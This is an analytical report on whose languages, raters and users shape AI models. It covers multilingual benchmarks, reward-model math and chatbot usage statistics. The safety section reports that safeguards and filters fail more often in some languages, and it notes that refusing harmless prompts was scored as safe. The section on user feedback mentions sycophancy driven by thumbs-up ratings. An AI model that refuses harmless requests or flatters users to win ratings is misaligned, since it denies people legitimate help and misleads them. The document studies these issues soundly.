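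Many languages also appear in just one dataset, so nobody can check results for them against a second dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the proportion at 36%, but they also report 48 of 219 languages, which is 22%. Specialized tests are no more balanced, with English appearing in 88% of the 388 medical benchmarks in *InclusionMed* (2026).

Translating a test does not change the subjects it covers. MMLU, a widely used English-language test, includes questions on American history and law. Passing a Yoruba translation of it is therefore little evidence that a model can answer what people in Nigeria want to know.

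Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, designed a test that separates language from subject. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in four Nigerian languages and translated them into English. The researchers then put the same questions to eight models about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The average share of correct answers was as follows:

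| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11.2% |

A translated American test would show only the drop in the first row. It would miss the 30-point drop from the first row to the last in the English column, which affects Nigerians even when they write in English. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised their scores on Nigerian facts by only 1.9 points, so composing answers in Yoruba was not the main problem. For most of the Nigerian questions, the models could not produce the fact in any language.

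The result is narrow because 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions drew on a single survey report, so a model that had memorized that report would have done far better. The models' weakness is evidently in official statistics rather than in information about Africa generally. In a wider test covering all 54 African countries, the best model scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics. Afolabi and colleagues also cite an earlier test of everyday African culture in which language was the larger obstacle.

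Translation errors can distort a score too. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both English and Yoruba, but the translators have garbled 5% of the Yoruba questions so badly that nobody could answer them. The model's Yoruba score is then 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, and the translation errors account for the whole 4.5-point gap. Errors on this scale occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 translated prompts from a well-known safety test. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, or 11% altogether.

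A translated test can also make a model look better than it is. If the English questions and answers were in the model's training data, it may recall the answers when it sees the same questions in another language. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the usual checks for leaked test questions look for matching text and so miss translations.

### How close the best models have come

The best models now score nearly as well in other languages as in English on a translated exam. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable model in the table and Haiku 5.5 the least.

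| Claude model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the leading model reached only 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba. That version used a different translation of MMLU, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 20 points.

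Reporting scores as percentages of the English score makes the remaining gaps look small. If a model scores 92% in English, a relative score of 98.5% in Yoruba means an actual score of 90.6%, and its error rate rises from 8% to 9.4%. A relative score of 87.0% means an actual score of about 80% and an error rate of about 20%. The weaker models are also cheaper. A Nigerian clinic or school that already pays for extra tokens has more reason to choose a cheap model, and would then also get the larger gap in quality.

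Passing an exam is also easier than mastering a language. For a second test, Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write two kinds of sentences, some with errors that cannot arise in English and others that looked wrong but were correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. The linguists had kept only sentences that at least two of five trial models misjudged, so the scores are low by design. Still, they are a reason not to let a model check a medical leaflet in a language its developers cannot read.

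### Safety results by language

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and mostly test those refusals in English and other well-resourced languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 safety entries in all the datasets they audited, and almost none for low-resource languages.

Early studies suggested that refusals were less reliable outside English, and some newer results agree. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 75 prompts in six languages. None of the model's English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. The Yoruba result is uncertain because no Yoruba speaker had checked the automatic labels on most of the answers counted as unsafe. On another set of prompts, the model seemed safer in Yoruba only because it could not write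 Yoruba well enough to produce the unwanted text.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise that relied on human judgments, found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models respond to children and found that weaker models did much worse in Urdu, including on harmless questions, while stronger models declined less. Companies often add a separate safety filter to a model. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that every family of filters it tested scored highest in English, so English results overstate the protection these filters provide in African languages.

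The largest of these studies complicates the pattern. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 *configurations*, meaning models run with particular settings. Unsafe responses were most common in English for 22 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

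A raw failure rate mixes several causes, which Zhang and colleagues separated with a statistical model from educational testing:

log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for a particular language. The difficulty combines how hard the prompt is in English (β), how hard the language is in general (γ) and any difficulty specific to that prompt in that language (τ). The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In this analysis, Grok had low robustness overall but did slightly better outside English. Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of prompts that were distinctly harder than in English, so low-resource languages still had language-specific problems.

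Models' failure to understand the question does not fully explain the reversal. In the check, 2.2% of Grok responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. A second set of prompts produced the same count, 22 of 53 configurations, but this time eight were from GPT and fewer were from Grok.

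However, the 61 configurations came from 16 models, so the 22 amount to far fewer than 22 independent findings. The study supports the modest conclusion that the choice of model can matter more than the language and that a developer cannot assume English is the safest case. A low rate of unsafe responses also does not prove that a model serves people well, because about 14% of the supposedly harmful prompts were harmless or mostly harmless according to an automated check, and the scoring counts refusing them as safe.

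### Can an untested language improve?

The optimistic case is that facts and skills transfer between languages. A model that learns something from English text can often use it in Yoruba, just as data about other people can reduce the error for a small group when the groups have enough in common. Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for low-resource languages in translation is shrinking with successive releases. *NaijaFacts* also provides some support. N-ATLaS, a small Nigerian model whose training included about 200,000 examples in Igbo, correctly answered 6% of the Igbo questions about Nigeria, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6. N-ATLaS is far smaller, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a large general model can outperform a small one adapted to the language. However, transfer cannot supply a fact that is missing from the training text in every language, and none of the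 eight models scored above 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language.

The pessimistic case is that there is little evidence of how well models work in most languages. Anthropic's table covers 15 languages including English, and the benchmarks in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues cover 219, out of some 7,000 in the world. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) cites research that examined six language models and classed 98% of African languages as unsupported. Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist in New Zealand who builds tools for the languages of Sri Lanka, argues in Massey University's *AI speaks English* that developers treat a task as done once it works in English. Many languages still have no spell-checker, for example.

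A language's share of web text allows a rough prediction of model quality, but the prediction would be least reliable for untested languages, where people most need it. A correlation of 0.86 means that the share accounts for about 74% of the variation among the languages in *M-GATE*. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled standard and an authority that sets the rules of grammar, and they left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. Untested languages are more likely to lack a settled standard or such an authority. Progress in the tested languages makes progress in the others plausible, but a hospital that needs a Kurdish translation tool would still have to test it.

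### Collecting the data, and owning it

In 2026, about 60 organizations and individuals joined a commitment that the Gates Foundation published as *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. They include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. They plan to collect data with consent, release it under open licenses and build benchmarks to track progress. The commitment sets no minimum accuracy that a tool must reach for its users to count toward the 3.4 billion, and it doesn't require any partner to spend a set amount.

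Governments are also collecting data. Barker reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models of the country's languages, and quotes a description of the project as a way to assert "cultural sovereignty." Unlike the couriers whom DoorDash pays for Spanish recordings, these contributors stand to gain a tool in their own language. It is unclear whether they will have any say over who else uses the recordings.

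The Gates Foundation's partners promise both open licenses and local ownership, but the two can conflict. If Togo's recordings are free for every developer, the largest foreign companies are best placed to turn them into products, and Togolese users may end up paying for a service built on their own donated speech. If the recordings are closed, Togo can charge for them or insist on local hosting, but developers with plenty of English data may leave the language out. Ranathunga's team faces the same choice with more than 100,000 matched sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, a project that Google funded at first. Ranathunga favors sharing the data openly, though she objects that Sri Lankans' data now goes to overseas systems they do not control.

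Training data and test data can have different owners or licenses. Open training text would let any developer improve a model, but a published test loses its value once its questions leak into the training text. A university or language academy could keep a few hundred test questions private and charge a fee to run them on each new model. Speakers would then have an independent measure of whether a company's product works in their language, even if they had given away the recordings used to build it.

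## Paid raters: whose preferences a reward model learns

After training a chatbot on web text, developers adjust it using human judgments, often from paid raters, who typically see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices and then scores far more answers than the raters could read, so the preferences of a small workforce can affect what the chatbot tells all its users.

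### From comparisons to a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank several answers to the same request.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. It gives any answer a number, the reward.
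4. The developer trains the language model further so that it produces answers with higher rewards.

The third step normally relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses response A over response B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

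Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Suppose answer A is secular and says that healing takes time, while answer B draws on the user's faith. Suppose also that 70% of the raters come from a group that prefers A nine times in ten, and 30% from a group that prefers it one time in ten. If all raters judge equally many pairs, the pooled preference for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. To reproduce this share, a reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.66/0.34), which by coincidence is also about 0.66.

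That difference is modest, but a model that simply maximizes reward always gives the higher-scoring answer, A. If hiring reverses the two groups' shares and the raters' preferences stay the same, the pooled preference for A falls to 34%, the difference becomes −0.66, and the model always answers B. Taking a majority vote before training the reward model makes the minority's preference harder to detect. With three raters drawn at random for each pair, A wins 73% of the votes, and the difference in rewards rises to 1.0.

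In practice, developers also penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the general solution, which for two answers amounts to:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model gave the two answers equally often. If β is 1, the trained model gives answer A 66% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. If β is 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the odds of A rise to about 760 to 1, so a two-thirds preference becomes a near-certainty. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only once in 10,000 times, the trained model would give A only about 7% of the time, even with β at 0.1.

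Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated this kind of amplification. They added signatures to chatbot answers, using first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters that preferred some of the names. A language model that initially used favored and unfavored names equally often came to use a favored name with 96% probability. Estimating the raters' bias and subtracting it removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but someone first had to declare that the names should not matter. A developer can work out from votes alone how raters differ from one another, but not whether a preference they all share is a bias or a sound judgment of quality.

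### Who the raters have been

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers gave applicants a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. According to Coyne, they also tended to turn down applicants whose labels matched the researchers' own less than 75% of the time, and they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences." Even so, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

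Other developers of that period also drew on narrow pools. OpenAI's earlier raters came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were White. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its raters and that the raters might not reflect its users.

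These figures are old, and few newer ones are available. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that major developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

Volunteer projects can disclose more. OpenAssistant, which aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, drew more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contributors were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. Those figures appear to come from a survey on the project's Discord server that had 270 replies, or about 2% of the volunteers. Active contributors were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may describe the whole group poorly. However, a small number of very active volunteers supplied a large part of the data, and the survey may describe those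 volunteers rather well.

Publicity also shaped the pool. English dominated because the project began among English-speaking programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had promoted it.

### Representative raters, similar answers

Zhang and colleagues at Meta tried to do better with their Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so other researchers can study disagreement among raters instead of a single winning answer.

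Before collecting the dataset, the team surveyed 15,000 other people, using a nationally representative sample from each of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a Llama model's default answer, two expressed opposite values, and one was balanced. Most requests tested one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures, either religious and traditional values versus secular ones or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

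Preferences varied widely within every country, with most people near the balanced answer. The researchers put the same requests to 21 leading language models. In English, almost all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. The exact 41% figure is uncertain because another model classified the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

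Raters can only choose among the answers a developer shows them, so this uniformity limits what they can teach a model. Developers usually generate those answers by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated this way included one with traditional values. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, raters who would have preferred a religious one cannot show it, and hiring more of them would not help. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values," the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment.

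### Auditing the finished models

An auditor can also examine a reward model directly. Elle (2025) did this for seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys and a separate set of people's conversations with chatbots. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model, converted the rewards to percentages that add up to 100, and compared these percentages with how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. The similarity score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they are as far apart as possible.

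How closely a reward model matched people's preferences depended more on the model than on the demographic group. On the chatbot data, the match between a model and all the participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings on the survey questions. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Prompting the reward models to take a particular group's perspective did not overcome these differences.

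The ranking may partly reflect how much the members of each group disagree with one another. On a yes-or-no question, a reward model that scores both answers equally would perfectly match a group split 50–50, but its match with a group split 90–10 would be only 0.6. Groups with strong, shared opinions would therefore look neglected even though the model favored neither answer. The audit also did not compare the reward models with the people who rated their training data, so it gives evidence about whose opinions the models' scores resemble, but much weaker evidence about the cause of that resemblance.

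In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human raters by region, age and sex. They had four small open models judge online posts for offensiveness, hate speech, violence or unacceptability. They calculated how far each human rater's judgments departed from a model's predictions. They then summarized the model in the same way, using the posts on which its judgment matched no human's, and identified the quarter of raters who most resembled it. If a model were equally close to every group, 25% of each group would fall in that quarter.

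All the raters came from one dataset, the only one with a good balance of backgrounds. When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always ranked last, with about 22% in the closest quarter, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania always ranked first, with about 29%. The young African men were the largest group, with 169 raters, so the researchers reject a shortage of raters as the explanation. They suspect the cause is the text the models were first trained on.

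That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Of the 169 men, 22% is about 37, and chance could easily produce that number instead of the 42 expected from an even split. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters, the order of the groups changed from model to model, and one Llama model was closer than average to the young African men. These raters also hadn't helped train the models, so how many of them there were could hardly have affected the result.

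### How much depends on the raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested raters' influence in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven models separately on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives, or from White instead of Black participants, raised emotional awareness scores by nearly 5 points.

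Who the raters were made a small difference. Raters within the same group often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. How that disagreement was handled mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for majority voting. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, so having more training examples cannot fully explain the advantage over majority voting.

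GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did the scoring in this experiment, so "emotional awareness" here means whatever that model rates as emotionally aware. A group with a different idea of emotional awareness could therefore appear to train worse models.

The worked example exaggerates the raters' influence because its groups disagree so sharply. A pooled preference is a weighted average, so changing the mix of raters can reverse the result only if most judgments in one group favor A and most in the other favor B. If one group chooses A 60% of the time and the other 55%, A wins with any mix. If the second group instead chooses A 45% of the time, B wins only when that group supplies more than two-thirds of the judgments.

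Demographic traits are also a crude guide to what a person prefers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites research in which raters' past ratings or stated values predicted their judgments better than such traits did. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites earlier evidence that differences between individuals often exceed those between groups. In its own experiments, five language models predicted human judgments from up to nine of the rater's traits. Predictions were usually best with one to three traits and got worse with the full list. The results partly reflect how badly models use such information, since a few traits did help in judging toxicity. Still, a pool balanced by age and sex could be lopsided on religion, which is what matters for the grieving user.

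#### What the model already prefers

The same ratings can produce different reward models, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest. Across the wider set, Gemma-based models likewise gave higher scores to words about relationships, and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement.

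The researchers also trained their own reward models under identical conditions. More ratings narrowed the difference between Gemma and Llama, but offsetting it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, which is 2,500 each for a team of 40 raters. Even that many did not close the gap with a third model family, Qwen, and two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The tests used single-word answers, so they may not predict how a chatbot would write a full reply to a grieving user, but they show that a reward model does not contain only its raters' preferences.

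#### Written principles and model judges

Developers can also reduce the raters' role by writing down what they want. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against principles written by people. A rule against assuming that a user is religious would favor the secular reply whatever the raters thought. Coyne points out that the principles express the preferences of the people who wrote them, while the model learns what the words mean from its training text. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles.

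Models are replacing human raters for other judgments too, because they cost much less. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with 971 human raters on how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The models matched White and college-educated raters best, and they matched men and women about equally well. Models not yet trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.047 for models with that training. At least some of the mismatch therefore seems to arise before models are trained on human feedback. Telling a model to judge as a member of a minority group often moved its ratings further from that group's real ratings.

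Raters' identity therefore does not always decide the outcome. It is most likely to do so where groups take opposite sides, the candidate answers include both options, and no written rule settles the matter. Groups may often take opposite sides on religion and politics. In other cases, the developer's other choices, such as the starting model, the instructions and the way of combining votes, can matter as much as which raters it hires.

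### Whose preferences should count

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider, as InstructGPT's contractors did. They can supply evidence about a fact or a community's standards. Or they can have authority of their own, as a small legislature representing the public. A developer that only wants to extend its own judgment has no reason to seek a representative pool. The argument over whose preferences should count arises when a developer claims that its raters do more than that.

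Suppose the users are 70% secular and 30% religious, like the raters in the first version of the example. The table gives the chance that a user receives the reply they prefer.

| Rule | Reply | Secular users | Religious users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user counts equally | Always A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Each religious user counts three times | Always B | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| Replies match the pooled preference | A 66%, B 34% | 63% | 37% | 55% |
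| The worse-off group does as well as possible | A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The chatbot asks about faith first | Each group's usual choice | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Counting each user equally is appealing, as it is in an election. If the raters' makeup differs from the users', reweighting the raters' judgments can correct the result. If 70% of raters but only 30% of users were secular, each secular judgment would count 3/7 and each religious one 7/3, and B would win. Reweighting requires knowing the makeup of both groups. Letting ordinary users do the rating would give the most frequent users extra weight. Coyne notes that majority rule is commonly defended on the grounds that people who lose one vote can win others, but this defense is weak for religious users if they are outvoted on every question about grief, marriage and child-rearing.

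A second view gives more weight to the people with the most at stake. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* already said it was important to include members of affected groups among the raters. In the example, B is the better choice if the wrong reply hurts a religious user more than 7/3 times as much as it hurts a secular one. The comparisons don't reveal that ratio, because both groups choose their favorite equally consistently. Someone has to estimate it from other evidence, and every group has a reason to claim that the harm to its own members is large.

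The people most affected by a system may not use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to write clinical notes. If only doctors rate the notes, their ratings may reward brevity even where a patient would want a symptom described in full.

Relying on informed raters makes most sense when an answer can be wrong. Suppose A and B are instead two claims about a safe drug dose, B is correct, and the 30% who usually choose it are pharmacists. The pooled vote still favors A. Adding raters makes the wrong result more likely, because each randomly chosen rater has only a 34% chance of being right, and a larger majority vote is more reliable only when that chance is above 50%. Expertise is less decisive in the original example. A grief counselor may know that either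 reply can hurt someone who does not share its assumptions, but has no special authority over what that person should believe.

Others reject the search for a single aggregate. Xu and colleagues discuss one such proposal, which is to train a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Applied strictly here, this gives every user an even chance of the right reply and lowers the average from 66% to 50%. It seems fairer to the minority, but it is hard to defend to a grieving user in either group who gets the wrong reply by chance.

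Asking the user does far better in this example, but guessing is riskier. If the chatbot guesses a user's group correctly 70% of the time, the average user does no better than if it always answered A, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 is again 66%. Demographic traits predict judgments poorly, so a chatbot that infers religion from a name or dialect might not reach even 70%. A balanced reply could also satisfy both groups without guessing. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, most people chose options near the middle, which comparing only A and B would not reveal.

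Separate answers do not work for every question. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it protects people other than the user, so the decision cannot depend on the user's own preference. For decisions that need one outcome, Xu and colleagues suggest copying the courts, which issue a single ruling but record the dissent. Coyne would divide the work by subject among developers, experts and representative panels, according to what each is suited to judge.

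That division would also make responsibility clearer. Coyne warns of developers who present raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting and correcting them to match the company's views. If such a model causes harm, the raters seem to share the blame for choices that the company controlled. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how a developer recruited its raters, what it told them and whose labels it used as the standard for rejecting them.

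## Frequent chatbot users: votes, ratings and logs

Developers have to pay raters, but once they release a chatbot, its users provide feedback for free. Conversation logs record what people ask and how they react to the answers. Users can also rate individual answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Public leaderboards collect votes on which competing model gave the better answer. Frequent chatbot users tend to supply the most data of all these kinds, and people who never use chatbots supply none.

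### Whose conversations the companies keep

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business customers' data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the reward signals in training. Before a launch, OpenAI also tests the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they use the product.

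Anthropic used to train on conversations with Claude only if users turned that setting on. Terms that took effect in September 2025 reversed the default (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had until October 8 to accept the terms, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. For users who agree to training, Anthropic extended data retention to five years (Anthropic, 2025). When a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and Wheeler notes that it may still process conversations reported through feedback after a user has opted out. Among users who opt out, the data may therefore still include those who often rate answers, but it mostly excludes those who never do.

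The default for business customers also keeps most of what people do through an employer's account out of the training data, so the conversations that remain are largely personal, plus work that people do on their own accounts.

### When one rater in twenty supplies most of the ratings

Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's answers in one week. Fifty of them give 40 ratings each, and the other 950 give one each. The 50 frequent raters are only 5% of the people but supply 2,000 of the 2,950 ratings, or 68%.

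Suppose also that the developer wants to know whether users prefer an agreeable tone or a frank one. The frequent raters choose the agreeable tone 70% of the time, and the others choose it 40% of the time. If every rating counts equally, the agreeable tone gets (2,000 × 0.7 + 950 × 0.4) / 2,950, or 60%. To count each person once, the developer divides each rating by the number of ratings that person gave. The agreeable tone then gets (50 × 0.7 + 950 × 0.4) / 1,000, or 41.5%, so the result changes to a preference for the frank tone.

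Giving each rating equal weight can make sense because frequent raters probably also receive more answers, so a developer who follows their ratings may please people in more conversations. Giving each person equal weight seems fairer when everyone gets the same tone, since one person's taste should not outweigh another's forty to one, but it requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

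Neither method includes users who never rate. If another 9,000 people use the chatbot without rating it, the 1,000 raters are volunteers whose tastes may be unusual. The developer could survey a random sample of the 9,000. People who don't use the chatbot are harder to reach because they have no account and no ratings to reweight, but they may still receive letters that a chatbot helped write. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, so more than seven billion people do not use it in a given week.

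### Who sends the messages

OpenAI publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT under the name OpenAI Signals. The latest release, in October 2026, uses a million messages a month, which a language model sorts by topic and purpose. The figures below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
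| Users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| Users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

People aged 18 to 24 still send 31% of the messages, though they make up only roughly 15% of the world's adults. People aged 65 and over are almost as numerous but send less than 3%. The imbalance is shrinking. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share sent by people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the past year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

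Quartz reported in 2025 that about 80% of ChatGPT's users had typically masculine names when it first came out. The present balance is a worldwide average, and countries differ widely. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users with typically feminine names send well over half of the messages in Brazil and Poland, while Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali are among the countries where use is most concentrated among users with typically masculine names. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to the same analysis.

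These statistics leave out business accounts, users who opted out of training and people who use Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent. This makes them a better description of the people whose conversations OpenAI may train on than of everyone who uses its models. The missing Codex data probably explains part of the fall in programming, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to Codex.

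Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's. The United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use in 2025 and India for 7.2%, according to Wanyoike (2026), in *Where people use Claude AI the most*. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and India about 18%. In its January 2026 usage report, Anthropic found that income per person explains much of the variation in use between countries, and that American states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding was 35% of Claude use in February 2026. The companies sort conversations differently, but the gap in coding use is wide enough to suggest that a model trained on Claude's logs would please rather different people from one trained on ChatGPT's. Comparable figures on the age and sex of Claude's users do not seem to be available.

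#### Heavy use and emotional use

These percentages don't show how many people sent the messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the company samples messages uniformly, so a person who sends 400 messages a month is a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as one who sends four. The 31% from young adults could come from many young people or from fewer who use ChatGPT constantly. OpenAI's 2025 usage study instead sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. The company notes that the change of method altered some of the shares.

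OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Anthropic found that people get better results from Claude the longer they use it, according to The Decoder. Logs and ratings thus come disproportionately from people who have learned to use chatbots well, and a test built on them may overstate how well a chatbot works for beginners.

Emotional use is even harder to gauge. In OpenAI's 2025 study, 1.9% of conversations involved advice on relationships and feelings or personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, and the researchers called this use "fairly small." ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. The 1.9% could come from every user devoting about one conversation in 50 to these subjects, or from some 13 million people with average levels of use talking about nothing else. In the second case,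 the number of people at risk of depending on a chatbot would be a serious concern. Counting each user's messages on these subjects would distinguish the two cases.

Outsiders have few ways to make such a count. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few labs hold most of the data on real use and that public datasets lean toward casual conversations. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, but it collected the data itself and gave them only aggregate results. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to survey volunteers from 159 countries in 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, but all of them already used Claude.

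### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

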